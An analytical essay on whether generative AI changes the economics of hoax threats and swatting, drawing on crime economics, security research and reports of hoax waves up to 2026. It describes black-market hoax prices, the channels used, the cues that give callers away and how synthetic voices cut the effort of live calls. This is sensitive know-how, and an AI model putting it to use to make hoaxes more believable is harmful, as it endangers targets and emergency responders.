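# Does AI Change the Economics of Hoax Threats When Hoaxes Are Already Nearly Free?

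## What is a hoax threat, and what does it cost each side?

A hoax threat is a false claim of a planned or ongoing attack, made to cause fear, disruption or an emergency response. Examples include an email about a nonexistent bomb in a school and a phone call about a nonexistent gunman on a campus. Swatting, named after the SWAT ("Special Weapons and Tactics") teams of American police forces, is a false report of an emergency meant to send armed police to a chosen place. The practice began among online video gamers in the early 2000s, according to The Week's *A 'swatting' epidemic* (2024). Players sent police to the homes of rivals who were livestreaming and watched the officers arrive.

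The terms "bomb threat" and "swatting" overlap. Prasad (2024), in *Swatting*, points out that a bomb threat announces an attack, while a swatting caller typically reports one already under way and so threatens nobody. He adds that many jurisdictions did not clearly treat such a call as a crime. The FBI uses "swatting" more broadly. Its August 2026 public announcement applies the term to hoax bomb threats, invented shootings and invented hostage-takings. It also describes a shift in targets from people the caller disliked to schools, hospitals, places of worship and government buildings.

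Email and internet calling had made such messages almost free to send well before generative AI arrived. People therefore dispute AI's effect, because a tool that lowers a cost already near zero should not matter much unless it changes something other than the cost.

### What the sender needs

Production cost here means the money, time and skill needed to make and send one threat. It excludes the risk of punishment and the nerve the sender needs, which varies more between channels than the money does.

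Email is the least demanding way to send a hoax threat. It is free, takes minutes, requires no skill beyond writing a paragraph, and spares the sender any conversation. *Los Angeles Schools Open Today; Threat Determined ‘Not Credible’* (Maxwell, 2015) reports that in December 2015 one emailed threat led officials to close all 900 schools in the Los Angeles district and keep 640,000 students at home. New York received a similar threat, judged it a hoax and opened its schools. But an emailed threat may go unread. *Motorist killed as police respond to bomb threat targeting Marjorie Taylor Greene* (Williams, 2024) describes a message to police in Rome, Georgia, about a pipe bomb in Greene's mailbox. The message sat in a junk folder from Friday evening until Monday morning.

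Sending a threat through a web form is about as cheap, but the message goes straight to emergency staff. South Korea runs an online reporting service for people who cannot easily phone, such as those with speech disabilities and foreign residents. The service required only a name and a phone number. The newspaper Asia Business Daily found that false reports through it twice led one school to evacuate all its students, 1,200 of them on one of those days. A single message sent through the service about Gwangmyeong railway station set off an explosives search of about 16 hours, according to another of the newspaper's reports.

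A live call still costs almost nothing, since callers can use VoIP (Voice over Internet Protocol, telephone calls carried over the internet), but the caller has to answer questions from a trained person. According to the FBI, callers can give themselves away with vague or shifting answers, mispronounced street names, or a calm that does not fit the story. One night in August 2025, GPAHE, the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, listened in while a man phoned Bucknell University's security office, claimed to be in the library and described an armed man walking towards him. The woman who answered promised to send police, and GPAHE rang the office to warn it. The same man then spent hours calling police departments in Michigan, which recognized the hoax. A call can still cause disruption when officials suspect a hoax. JC Post (2026) reported that in June 2026, the town of Hays, Kansas,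 evacuated its library even though dispatchers and officers had concluded that a bomb caller was probably a fraud.

Playing a recording takes less nerve than making a live call and far less time, because the sender can prepare one message and play it to many targets. But a recording cannot answer questions. Synthetic speech had partly solved that problem by 2023, when VICE reviewed 35 recordings posted by "Torswats", a swatter for hire on the messaging app Telegram. All but two seemed to use a computer-generated voice, and the caller could apparently change its words fast enough to reply to the operator. VICE could not tell whether the voice came from an AI tool or older speech software. By November 2026, *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers* (Diaz, 2026) had reported that swatters increasingly use AI voices and sound effects, and that the results are remarkably believable.

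### What buyers pay

People nevertheless sell hoaxes. In 2017 the news agency AP reported on court documents that linked Michael Kadar, a teenager charged over threats to Jewish community centres and schools, to an advertisement on AlphaBay, an online black market. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported the highest price in the advertisement. The other sellers in the table are Tyler Barriss, who swatted gamers' rivals for a fee; Torswats; and Purgatory, an online group that claimed responsibility for a series of false campus-shooter reports in August 2025. Argentino's *Observations from the Depths #1* gives different prices for Purgatory from those in The College Fix, which drew on the New York Times. The newest figure comes from the *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026), which the Public Safety Threat Alliance produced with APCO, the association of emergency-call staff.

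| Seller | Offer | Asking price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaBay advertisement, 2017 | Emailed bomb threat to one school | $30 | AP |
| AlphaBay advertisement, 2017 | Emailed threat to several schools, with someone framed for it | $90 | JTA |
| Tyler Barriss, 2017 | Swatting call | About $10 | *A 'swatting' epidemic* |
| Torswats, 2023 | Closing a school | $75 | VICE |
| Torswats, 2023 | Police handcuff the victim and search the house | $50 | VICE |
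| Purgatory, August 2025 | Swatting a school or university | $20 | Argentino |
| Purgatory, after the publicity | Swatting a school | $95 | The College Fix |
| Market average, June 2026 | School closure or armed police at a home | $50 to $75 | Public Safety Threat Alliance |

These are asking prices, and the evidence that anyone paid them is uneven. AP could not establish that Kadar had a paying customer, although an AlphaBay user posted a positive review the day after a California high school evacuated ("got the day cut short"). The evidence for the Torswats trade is stronger, since authorities in Iowa charged a 16-year-old with ordering threats against a local high school. The 2026 average may repeat old prices rather than reflect current ones, since the alliance gives no calculation for it and the two ends of its range are exactly the two Torswats prices from 2023.

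Even so, the work of producing a threat cannot explain the prices. Anyone who can place an order on a black market can send an email. The AlphaBay seller charged extra to frame somebody, which by the seller's own account meant adding a name to the text. If the two reports describe the same service, Purgatory's price rose from $20 to $95 in a period when the group had become famous but making a phone call had not changed. Just Security's *Swatting Attacks and Nihilistic Violent Extremism* puts the group's fee at up to $100 for offline attacks such as "bricking", which carry a higher immediate risk that someone will intervene.

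The buyer pays for someone who will risk arrest, has practice at sounding frightened, and is willing to go through with the threat. The AlphaBay seller offered refunds if a threat produced no evidence of success, so part of the fee was insurance against failure. The buyer still bears some risk of arrest, as the charge against the Iowa teenager shows.

The sellers do not seem to earn much. Alan Filion, whom police arrested as the suspected operator of Torswats, made over 375 swatting and threat calls in about 17 months "for both profit and recreation", according to the US Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. If he had sold 375 calls at $75 each, he would have made about $28,000, and he presumably made much less.

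### What the other side pays

Estimates of the cost to responders and targets range from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions, mostly because they include different costs.

Police payroll is the best-documented cost. In 2019 the Calgary police calculated the cost of one series of false calls, 23 of them within a month to a single neighbourhood, and Global News published the calculation. Officers spent about 612 hours responding and 36 staff spent about 1,075 hours investigating, for a total of roughly 180,000 Canadian dollars, excluding the hours of call takers and dispatchers. Finding the caller cost more than answering the calls, so estimates that cover only the response can leave out much of the cost.

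South Korean authorities produce similar figures because they sue hoaxers. A court ordered a man who had threatened a Seoul department store on YouTube to pay 12.56 million won ($9,136) for the deployment of 277 personnel, including wages, overtime, fuel and meals, according to The Korea Times' *Man ordered to pay full damages for wasting police resources* (2026). Police in Incheon claimed 75.44 million won, about $55,000 at the same exchange rate, from a high school student's group over 13 posts that led to the deployment of 633 people. Financial News' *75.44 Million Won in ‘Financial Therapy’ Billed to High Schooler* (2026) explains that the claim covered hourly pay by rank, vehicle fuel and used-up equipment. These sums exclude the target's losses. The department store lost an estimated 500 to 600 million won in sales, Asia Business Daily reported, about 40 to 48 times the police bill.

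American figures per incident are rougher. Campus Safety Magazine's *School Swatting Threats* (2024) collects several:

- The Anti-Defamation League, a civil-rights group, says at least $10,000 for any swatting, without investigation, repairs or counselling.
- Lauren Shapiro, a professor at the City University of New York, says $15,000 to $25,000.
- David Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, says at least $100,000 for a school, counting the SWAT call-out, off-duty officers and outside agencies.
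- Don Beeler, head of the software vendor TDR Technology Solutions, multiplies $125 to $150 an hour by the officers present and arrives at $50,000 to $100,000 for one school.

Beeler's range implies at least 330 officer-hours at a single school, more than half the hours Calgary spent responding to its whole series. That is possible when every nearby agency sends people, but it is not an average for all hoaxes. Even the lowest figure on the list is more than 130 times the $75 a buyer might pay.

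The multi-million-dollar totals are less trustworthy. The most quoted one, $62 million for the 2025 wave against more than 40 American universities, also comes from TDR. It works out at about $56 for each of the 1.1 million students the company counted as affected. FOX 26's *Texas school bomb threats* reported that TDR based its total for Texas schools on lost instructional time. A total calculated that way grows with enrolment, regardless of what the police did.

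*Here's How Much Closing Schools for a Terror Threat Cost L.A.* (Chan, 2015) reports that the Los Angeles school district put its loss from the 2015 closure at $29 million, while the state superintendent's office thought it might be nearer $50 million. Both sums were state funding that the district stood to lose because students had not attended, and the superintendent said the state could reimburse it, according to ABC7's *LAUSD schools lose $29M, reopen under increased security after threat* (2015). The $29 million was therefore largely a possible transfer between public accounts. The actual loss was a day of teaching, police overtime and the wages of parents who stayed at home, and officials had no figure for it that week. New York kept its schools open and avoided nearly all of these losses.

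Injuries and deaths are rare, but they are the worst of the harm. In 2017 police in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old father of two, after a call by Barriss, the man who charged about $10. The city paid $5 million to settle the family's lawsuit. At least one person has died of a heart attack during a swatting. Responding to a hoax is also dangerous. Mo Canady, who leads an association of school police officers, told Hughes (2022), in *The cost of false reports of school shootings*, that an emergency drive to a school raises the risk for everyone on the road. After the junk-folder email in Georgia, a bomb squad officer on the way to headquarters collided with a car, and the car's 66-year-old driver died. Repeated hoaxes do further harm. *‘People have died this way’* (Jordan and Campos, 2026) reports that a Milwaukee couple whom hoaxers swatted 55 times reached a $575,000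 settlement.

### Who sends hoaxes, and why

The Milwaukee campaign reportedly began with a grudge over a remark that a comedian was not funny. Other senders want attention or a laugh. Members of the Incheon group mocked the police and fire crews who responded, but they also posted threats in the names of peers they had fallen out with and took requests to get a school closed for the day. A one-day closure is enough for a pupil who wants to miss lessons or an exam. Some senders seek money through fees, donations from listeners to a broadcast prank call or, in a March 2026 case in the Public Safety Threat Alliance's report, a $10,000 ransom demand in an AI-generated voice. Some targets are political, and the alliance counts more than 50 swattings of members of Congress during the 2024 election cycle. The man who sent the Gwangmyeong Station message, who already had a suspended sentence for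 a phoned bomb threat, told police that he was upset.

These people face different obstacles. A member of Purgatory who makes live calls while friends listen and laugh isn't held back by nerves, because performing for them is the reward. Nerves may be the main obstacle for a pupil who wants a day off, and a synthetic voice could remove that obstacle for less than Torswats charged.

Sceptics argue that emailing a threat is already free, so the risk of arrest limits how many hoaxes people send, and AI does not change that limit. Others argue that AI does change the economics, because fabricated evidence, personal details and wording that filters do not recognize make each hoax more likely to draw a police response.

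## If threats are nearly free to send, what limits their number?

The sceptics' argument comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as a choice a person makes if he expects more satisfaction from it than from other uses of his time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different benefits and costs.

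### A formula for the decision to send

Simplified and applied to hoax threats, the rule is that a person sends a threat if

b > e + c + pF

Here b is the benefit to the sender, e is the effort and nerve that sending takes, c is the money cost, p is the chance of punishment, and F is how bad the punishment would be in money terms, so pF is the expected penalty. Becker counted "psychic" income as part of the benefit, so b can include the fun of watching police arrive, revenge on a rival or a day off school. His own formula is more general and reduces to this one for people who are indifferent to risk, to whom a 1% chance of losing $50,000 seems exactly as bad as a certain loss of $500.

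As an illustration, suppose p is 1%, F is worth $50,000, the effort and nerve are worth $20 and the money cost is 10 cents. (The $50,000 is invented, but it is close to what police in Incheon claimed for a whole series of posts.) The expected penalty is then $500, so the person sends the threat only if it is worth more than $520.10 to him.

Suppose AI cuts the money cost from 10 cents to a tenth of a cent. That saves less than 10 cents on a total of more than $500, so almost nobody's decision changes. Halving the chance of punishment would lower the total by $250, about 2,500 times as much. Someone who values the hoax at $400 would still not send it if AI cut the money cost, but would send it if the chance of punishment halved.

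The table gives the amount that a hoax must be worth before it is sent by someone who expects a 1% chance of punishment and by someone who is sure of getting away with it.

| Situation | Expects a 1% chance | Expects no punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | $520.10 | $20.10 |
| Money cost falls to a tenth of a cent | $520.00 | $20.00 |
| Effort and nerve fall from $20 to $2 | $502.10 | $2.10 |
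| Chance of punishment halves | $270.10 | $20.10 |

The sceptics have the first person in mind. A lower money cost doesn't matter to him, and even a large drop in effort changes the total by only about 3.5%.

The model alone does not prove the sceptics right, though. Becker's equation for the number of offences puts everything other than the chance and size of punishment into one leftover variable, including legal income and willingness to break the law. AI could act through that variable, by making a hoax easier or more rewarding, even if the chance and size of punishment stayed the same. So the sceptics must also claim that potential senders see the expected penalty as large compared with everything else they weigh.

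Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment affects offending more than its severity does. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk, since someone indifferent to risk would respond equally to halving the chance of punishment and halving its severity. It seems plausible that people who swat for an audience like risk. If so, anything that affects tracing would matter even more, and threats of longer sentences would matter less.

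### People who do not expect punishment

The p that matters is the sender's own estimate. For a sender who feels untraceable, pF is close to zero whatever the real arrest rate, so the total depends almost entirely on e. In the table, cutting effort and nerve from $20 to $2 lowers this sender's total by almost 90%.

The prices in the hoax trade suggest that such people exist. Torswats charged $75 to close a school. A seller who worked only for money, and who considered punishment as bad as losing $50,000, would accept that only if he thought the chance of punishment was below about one in 670. At Purgatory's lower price of $20, the chance would have to be below one in 2,500. The calculation is rough because sellers such as Filion also enjoyed making the calls. A seller who got enjoyment he valued at $425 from a call could rationally accept $75 and a 1% risk of punishment. In either case, the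 expected penalty was not enough to stop him.

A sceptic can fairly reply that sellers are a biased sample. People who already send hoaxes were not stopped by fear, so they reveal little about the larger number who may have been. AI would add senders only from a narrower group of people who want to send a hoax and do not expect punishment, but find it too difficult or too frightening. How many senders AI adds therefore depends on the size of that group.

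AI can plausibly lower e in several ways. Someone who writes a language badly can get fluent text, a caller with a telltale accent or a shaking voice can use a synthetic voice, and inventing a consistent story takes less time. Most of this matters for calls, since emailing a threat already took little effort. Less effort also leaves less time to reconsider, which could matter for someone acting in anger. The man who sent the Gwangmyeong Station message was upset, and he sent it even though he knew p and F from an earlier conviction.

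Another gap in the worked example is that it holds b fixed. A sender who wants a school closed benefits only if it closes, so b is the value of closure to him multiplied by the chance of closure. If closure is worth $1,000 to him and officials act on 40% of such threats, b is $400, less than the $520.10 he needs. If believable fabricated evidence raised the chance to 60%, b would be $600 and he would send the threat, even though the cost and the risk of arrest had not changed. This is the best reply to the sceptics, and it concerns how officials respond more than how threats are produced. But where officials act even on threats they doubt, as in Hays, better evidence cannot raise the chance of success by much.

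### More senders or more threats from each

The number of hoax threats is the number of senders multiplied by the average number of threats each one sends. AI could change either, and a count of incidents does not show which one changed. Filion's 375 calls add as much to a national total as one call each from 375 teenagers, but police could end Filion's calls with one arrest.

Each additional threat also probably adds less to a person's expected penalty than the one before. Suppose that police have an independent 1% chance of solving each case, that investigations take longer than the series of threats, and that the punishment is the same however many threats police trace to him. The first threat adds $500 to his expected penalty. The hundredth adds only about $185, because there is already a 63% chance that police will catch him for at least one of the first 99. The 375th adds about $12.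 Real courts punish longer series more heavily, and each new threat may give investigators another clue, so the actual decline is probably less steep. But Filion's 48-month sentence works out to about four days per call, which suggests that punishment does not grow in proportion to the number of threats.

For someone who has already sent many threats, then, the time and effort of sending another could matter more than the risk of arrest, even if fear of arrest would have kept most people from starting. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, calls an attack scalable if its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. Spam fits this definition, but attacks that need effort for each target don't. Herley had already drawn this contrast in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010).

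By this definition, emailed bomb threats were scalable long before generative AI, but live swatting calls were not, because a person had to conduct every conversation. A synthetic voice that can hold the conversation by itself would make calls more like emails by reducing the labor each one takes, even though neither channel costs much money.

It is less clear whether prolific callers were short of time. Filion averaged fewer than one call a day over about 17 months. Someone willing to spend whole evenings on it could have made many more, so he may have been limited by how many calls he wanted to make or how many customers he had. Producing threats faster would not obviously have raised his total.

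### Why most feasible attacks never happen

The same puzzle arises on a larger scale in computer security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from the observation that most internet users ignore most security advice yet come to no harm. In one survey, about 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, but estimates of the share of users who had an account hijacked in a year were below 5%. If attackers exploited every weakness, many more people would be victims.

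Their answer is that a mass attack has to pay on average, across everyone the attacker tries. An attacker's expected profit is roughly

(1 − s) × (sum of qG over all targets) − C

where q is the chance that a given target falls for the attack, G is the gain from that target, s is the chance that a bank or other provider blocks the fraud, and C is the cost of attacking the whole group. Guessing that a bank customer uses her dog's name looks like easy money if the attacker already knows that she does. But suppose that 1% of users choose their dog's name, that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1%, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account in every million. If a hundred criminals have the same idea, they all arrive at that one account and share what is in it. The careless customer escapes because too few others are careless in the same way.

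Florêncio and Herley give another reason that applies directly to AI, which is that a method can work and still go unused because an easier one exists. Researchers had found an elegant way to defeat the PIN check on European payment cards, but thieves had little reason to use it while the same terminals also accepted American cards that had no such check. Similarly, a hoaxer whose plain email closes a school gains nothing by also fabricating a recording. This is good reason to expect little use of fabricated evidence wherever crude threats still succeed, though its use should grow if responders learn to dismiss crude threats.

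The rest of their explanation doesn't fit hoaxes well. Florêncio and Herley apply it only to attackers who want money and do not know their victims, and they explicitly exclude revenge, curiosity, emotion and the desire for notoriety, which are most of the reasons people send hoaxes. A thief with a stolen password still has to turn it into cash, which Herley considers the hard part. Banks can reverse most transfers, so the thief needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the stolen money and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse. The supply of mules therefore limits the whole business. A hoaxer has no similar step to complete, because he has what he wanted once the building empties.

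A pupil who wants one particular school closed is also a different kind of attacker. Florêncio and Herley accept that somebody who pursues a single target will look for its weakest point, so the target cannot neglect any defence. A school that evacuates after every email is not protected by other schools' caution.

Herley's argument still tests the claim that hoaxes are free. He points out that if an attack truly cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and we would wonder why there is so little spam. He concludes that cost is the "principal brake" on attackers. Schools do not receive bomb threats every hour, so something other than the price of an email must limit the number. It could be the expected penalty, as the sceptics hold, or the effort and nerve required. It could equally be that b is zero or negative for nearly everyone, since most people have no wish to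 terrify a school and would not do it even with a guarantee of impunity. The low number of threats does not by itself favour one explanation over another. If lack of desire is the main limit, the sceptics are right that AI will not multiply hoaxes, but wrong that the expected penalty is the reason.

The argument about average profit also holds only as long as each target takes substantial effort. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models remove much of that effort. Attackers used to choose between a crude attack on millions of people and a careful attack on one valuable victim. A model that can read each victim's files and adapt to them lets attackers tailor attacks on a large scale. The model doesn't have to be reliable, since a 10% failure rate only reduces the takings by 10%. The paper considers only attackers who want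 money, so it does not show that hoaxers will behave this way. It does show that when an attack comes to require much less effort, the fact that nobody has bothered with it so far is weak evidence that nobody will. The same would apply to threats tailored to each target.

### The parallel with misinformation

Scholars of false news have had almost the same debate about AI. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Extra supply would matter only if misinformation were scarce, or if many people were looking for it and failing to find it. But it is cheap to make, much of it goes unnoticed, and a small group of very active users consumes most of it.

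They were just as doubtful about quality and personalization. Photoshop had long allowed people to make convincing fakes, and fact-checkers struggled more with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. The main expense of personalized messages was reaching people, which generative AI did not make cheaper.

The parallel works well for emailed threats, because anyone who wants to send one already can, and a faster way of writing them satisfies no unmet demand. It works less well for calls, where the trade in hoaxes looks much like unmet demand. AI does little for buyers who want a stranger to take the risk of arrest, but it could help others who may be unable to sound like a frightened witness.

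Emergency staff have to attend to the threats they receive, while a false news story competes for the attention of people who can scroll past it. Apart from accidents such as the junk folder in Georgia, hoax threats therefore face little of the difficulty in reaching an audience that protects the public from most misinformation.

Later evidence about misinformation has mostly favoured the sceptics. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted. They found that traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more. Simon and Altay also wrote the 2023 paper, with a third author, so their review is not an independent test of the sceptics' view.

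Its explanations for the result also have little to do with hoaxes. Much of Simon and Altay's case is that voters are very hard to persuade by any means. They cite Kalla and Broockman's 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments, which put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections at zero. They also cite an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) that showed some 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect, and a study by Pfänder and Altay (2025), which found across 40 countries that people are good at spotting false news and tend to err towards disbelief.

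Ignoring a real gunman is far worse than sending officers to an empty library, so a dispatcher will act on a report she thinks is probably false. The caller doesn't have to change her mind about anything important and only has to keep the story going for a few minutes. In that respect a hoax is closer to a scam than to propaganda. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote that alarm about misinformation might overshadow other AI problems, including scams and identity theft.

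### What AI adds to existing tools and defences

All these arguments compare AI with what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for making that comparison. It was designed for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but it suits other tools equally well. An analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, and describes the existing risk and defences. Then the analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, including work on voice-cloning scams and personalized phishing emails, and found six of the analyses incomplete.

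They also worked through two cases, with opposite results. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgment was soon out of date. By May 2025 Carlini and colleagues had reported that language models could find and exploit simple flaws in software with few users.

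Their other case, fake sexual images of real people, is more instructive about hoaxes. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, and an automated service on Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable, because people with no expertise could now make images of a specific person. If AI voices similarly enable people who could never have carried off a live call, the fact that others could already do so doesn't show that the marginal risk is small.

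The test also supports the sceptics. Kapoor and colleagues note that existing filters can catch phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. Similarly, better prose gives the sender of a threat no advantage if police judge it by checking whether anyone at the scene has seen anything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also treats the added risk as minimal where a model only replicates something cheap and accessible elsewhere, but adds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the harm expected from cyberattacks and biological weapons without AI separately from the harm that AI adds, though the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical threshold.

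How much AI appears to have changed hoax threats can depend on the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, but the increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI developers who measure against shifting baselines. The AI voices of 2026 may look like a modest improvement over the computer-generated voice that Torswats was using in 2023, but they remove most of the work for a live caller of 2015, who had to do all the talking himself. The comparison with 2015 is the right one for asking what AI has done to hoaxes, provided that some of the change is attributed to older speech software.

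An emailed threat with no supporting evidence already costs almost nothing to produce, so the sceptics are right that AI barely changes its cost. For calls, the two sides predict different prices. If AI can replace a practised caller, some buyers should start making their own hoaxes and sellers should have to charge less. Prices should hold up, though, if buyers are mainly paying someone else to risk arrest. The known prices show no fall up to June 2026, which fits the sceptics' view slightly better. But the newest average may be out of date, and hoaxes that people make themselves don't appear in the price data.

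## Have hoax waves grown since synthetic voices arrived?

There is no clear sign so far that hoax waves have become larger or more frequent since synthetic voices arrived. A hoax wave is many hoax threats sent within days or weeks by one sender or group, or by imitators. Synthetic voices should have increased the size or number of waves if the effort of talking to an operator used to hold callers back. Among the 2026 waves in which officials heard a synthetic voice, those with a count reached roughly seven to 14 schools each. Live callers had already produced larger waves, and people sending emails had produced far larger ones.

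### Large waves without synthetic voices

Michael Kadar, the teenager whom court documents linked to the AlphaBay advertisement, made his calls from Israel and electronically disguised his voice as a woman's. US investigators attributed at least 245 calls to him between early January and early March 2017, many of them to Jewish community centres. An imitator, Juan Thompson, made a smaller number of threats, and the FBI arrested him at the beginning of March. Israeli police arrested Kadar on 23 March, and an Israeli court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. The Anti-Defamation League counted 161 bomb threats to Jewish institutions in the first quarter of 2017 and 163 in the whole year. If it used the same method for both counts, only two threats came after March, and the wave nearly stopped with Kadar's arrest.

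Emailed threats reached many more targets. On 13 December 2018, thousands of organizations in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received an email claiming there was a bomb in their building and demanding $20,000 in bitcoin. The wording and the explosive named differed between copies, so senders could already produce some variation four years before ChatGPT. Many recipients evacuated, but almost nobody paid. In October 2023, emailed bomb threats reached hundreds of schools in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, and in May 2024 Slovak police counted more than 1,100 threatened schools in one day.

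India has had repeated waves of hoax threats. On 1 May 2024, emails emptied more than 100 schools in and around Delhi. The Indian government counted 999 hoax threats to airlines and airports between January and mid-November 2024, about ten times the number for 2023. Many of these were social media posts. Careers360's *Delhi* (2026) reports that at least seven Delhi schools received threats on 13 February 2026 and three more schools evacuated on 19 February. Police there did not mention AI, and blamed chains of VPNs (virtual private networks, which hide where a message comes from) and encrypted email services for making the senders hard to find.

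A language model could have written any of the messages sent since 2023, but it would have made little difference, because a sender needs to write only one text to threaten 1,100 schools. Hoaxes against Indian airlines also rose tenfold in a year through a channel that needs no voice, so a sudden jump is not enough to show that AI caused it.

Phone calls are the better test, since a live call requires much more from the sender. The largest wave of school calls came in autumn 2022, and Kuykendall summarizes NPR's and Wired's findings about it in *Reports*. NPR counted 182 schools in 28 states that received false reports of attackers between 13 September and 21 October, or about six per school day. Most of the incidents came from fewer than a dozen phone numbers, and many calls came from an internet phone account with links to servers in Ethiopia. In a memo that Wired obtained, the FBI attributed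 many of the calls to one man with a heavy accent.

The same man may have been active for months. Michigan Public (2022) reported that NPR had obtained audio of a hoax bomb alert from that spring, and that the voice, accent and story were very similar. Minnesota officials told Wired that at least 26 schools in the state had received false reports from the same person or group since March.

If the FBI was right, one person talking to operators himself produced much of a wave that covered more than half the American states. NPR's count ended about six weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Nor was he unique in his output. Alan Filion made over 375 calls, and MCAC's *Texas juvenile arrested, accused of more than 100 bomb threats* describes a 2024 case in which investigators linked one minor to threats against homes, grocery stores and schools in several states. (MCAC is Maryland's centre for sharing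 police intelligence, and it reposts news from elsewhere.)

Callers had also found ways to save effort and add realism before the AI calls of 2026. On 22 February 2023, hoax calls sent schools across Colorado into lockdown. According to KUNC (2023), some of the calls seemed to arrive in alphabetical order by school name, and many came from the same number on TextNow, an app for internet calls and messages. The caller who targeted Boulder's high school sounded like a man, and the city's police chief, who listened to the call, told The Denver Gazette (2023) that it had "very realistic gun sounds in the background".

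### How firmly anyone has established AI in the 2026 calls

The firmest statement that a hoax used AI comes from Georgia, where automated voice messages threatened six schools in Jackson County and one in neighbouring Hall County on 14 August 2026. Hall County's superintendent told parents that state investigators were corroborating with the FBI that the threat was "certainly AI-generated", WSB-TV reported. That claim is second-hand. Jackson County's description was vaguer, "something like an AI-generated call", which WSB-TV attributed to the sheriff in the same story and to the school superintendent in *Bomb threats disrupted students at 2 Metro Atlanta school districts*.

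Seven Vermont schools received a bomb threat on 3 June 2026. VTDigger described a garbled, AI-generated voice that read the same script each time, but did not say who had identified it as AI. The state's public safety commissioner, Jennifer Morrison, spoke more generally of "automated processes". She thought it "incredibly likely" that one person or group was responsible, but would not confirm it while the investigation continued.

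Colorado officials disagreed, or at least expressed different degrees of confidence, about whether AI was used in the calls of 14 January 2026. Sheriffs said that at least 14 schools received AI-generated robocalls, according to a summary by the local broadcaster KRDO on the aggregator Ground News (2026). MCAC's *Colorado Division of Homeland Security investigates school threats* reports threats to at least 11 schools, by email as well as phone, and only a "possible link" to AI. The City of Alamosa's *Bomb Threat and Active Shooter Threat to Alamosa High School* (2026) refers to an automated call campaign and does not mention AI.

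Two weeks later, Wyoming high schools found bomb threats in voicemails left late in the evening of 27 January. *High Schools Across Wyoming Received Automated Bomb Threats On Wednesday* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a sheriff's officer who described "a foreign accent and a robotic voice cover". The voice could have been synthetic, or it could have been a person using a voice changer, much as Kadar did.

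The evidence that AI was used in Kentucky is weaker still. According to *Wave of school bomb threats rocks Kentucky amid suspected robocall scheme* (Compton, 2026), state police said on 5 May that a robocalling campaign might be behind threats to schools across the state. A robocall is any call a computer places automatically, and it can play an ordinary recording of a person. One of the Kentucky calls did use a digitized voice, according to *KSP Probes Wave of School Bomb Threats After Anderson County High Evacuated*, from the aggregator Particle.news.

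Callers threatened at least nine zoos in six states in spring 2026, but nothing in the coverage points to a synthetic voice. *Series of Swatting Hoaxes Hits U.S. Zoos*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, reports that the Columbus Zoo in Ohio evacuated about 5,000 people on 2 May and evacuated again three days later after a second hoax. It also reports that 230 people were moved after a bomb threat in Louisville. Neither that article nor the AP's *Hoax calls prompt evacuations, closures at several US zoos* (Bryan, 2026) mentions AI. The closest link is a Kentucky sheriff's remark to a local station that zoos are among the usual targets of robocall campaigns, which is too little evidence to count the zoo calls as an AI wave.

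In *'A widespread, multi-jurisdictional hoax'*, Everett (2026) reported on 19 November that false threats had locked down schools in Alabama. Police responded in Madison, Auburn, Hoover and Homewood, and dismissal was late in Enterprise. The cause of this latest wave was also not yet public.

Part of the problem is that by 2026 a robotic voice on the phone was likely to be called AI in one town and something else in the next. When threats closed a hair salon in Sierra Vista, Arizona, in June, the City of Sierra Vista's *SVPD investigates bomb threats, finds no danger* (2026) described the caller's voice as "altered and digitized". Computers could read text aloud in a flat, robotic tone long before generative AI, so an investigator cannot identify the software from the tone alone. An investigator would need to find the account or device that made the audio, or at least analyse the recording,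 to be sure. None of the officials in these cases described doing either.

Even firmly identifying a voice as AI-generated would not prove that AI made a wave possible. The Wyoming messages, and at least the first one in Georgia, sat on voicemail until staff arrived. The caller did not have to answer questions, so older speech software or a recording of a person would have worked. Discussing the Georgia calls, cybersecurity experts told WSB-TV that automated threats were not new, though one of them, Beau Woods, expected AI to make such threats faster and easier to produce.

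The senders also used few of AI's other supposed advantages. The Vermont schools all heard the same script. Colorado investigators thought the schools there had probably received the same threat, and the messages in two Wyoming counties matched. A Wyoming officer thought the sender had just worked from a list of high schools' phone numbers, much as the alphabetical caller seems to have done in Colorado in 2023.

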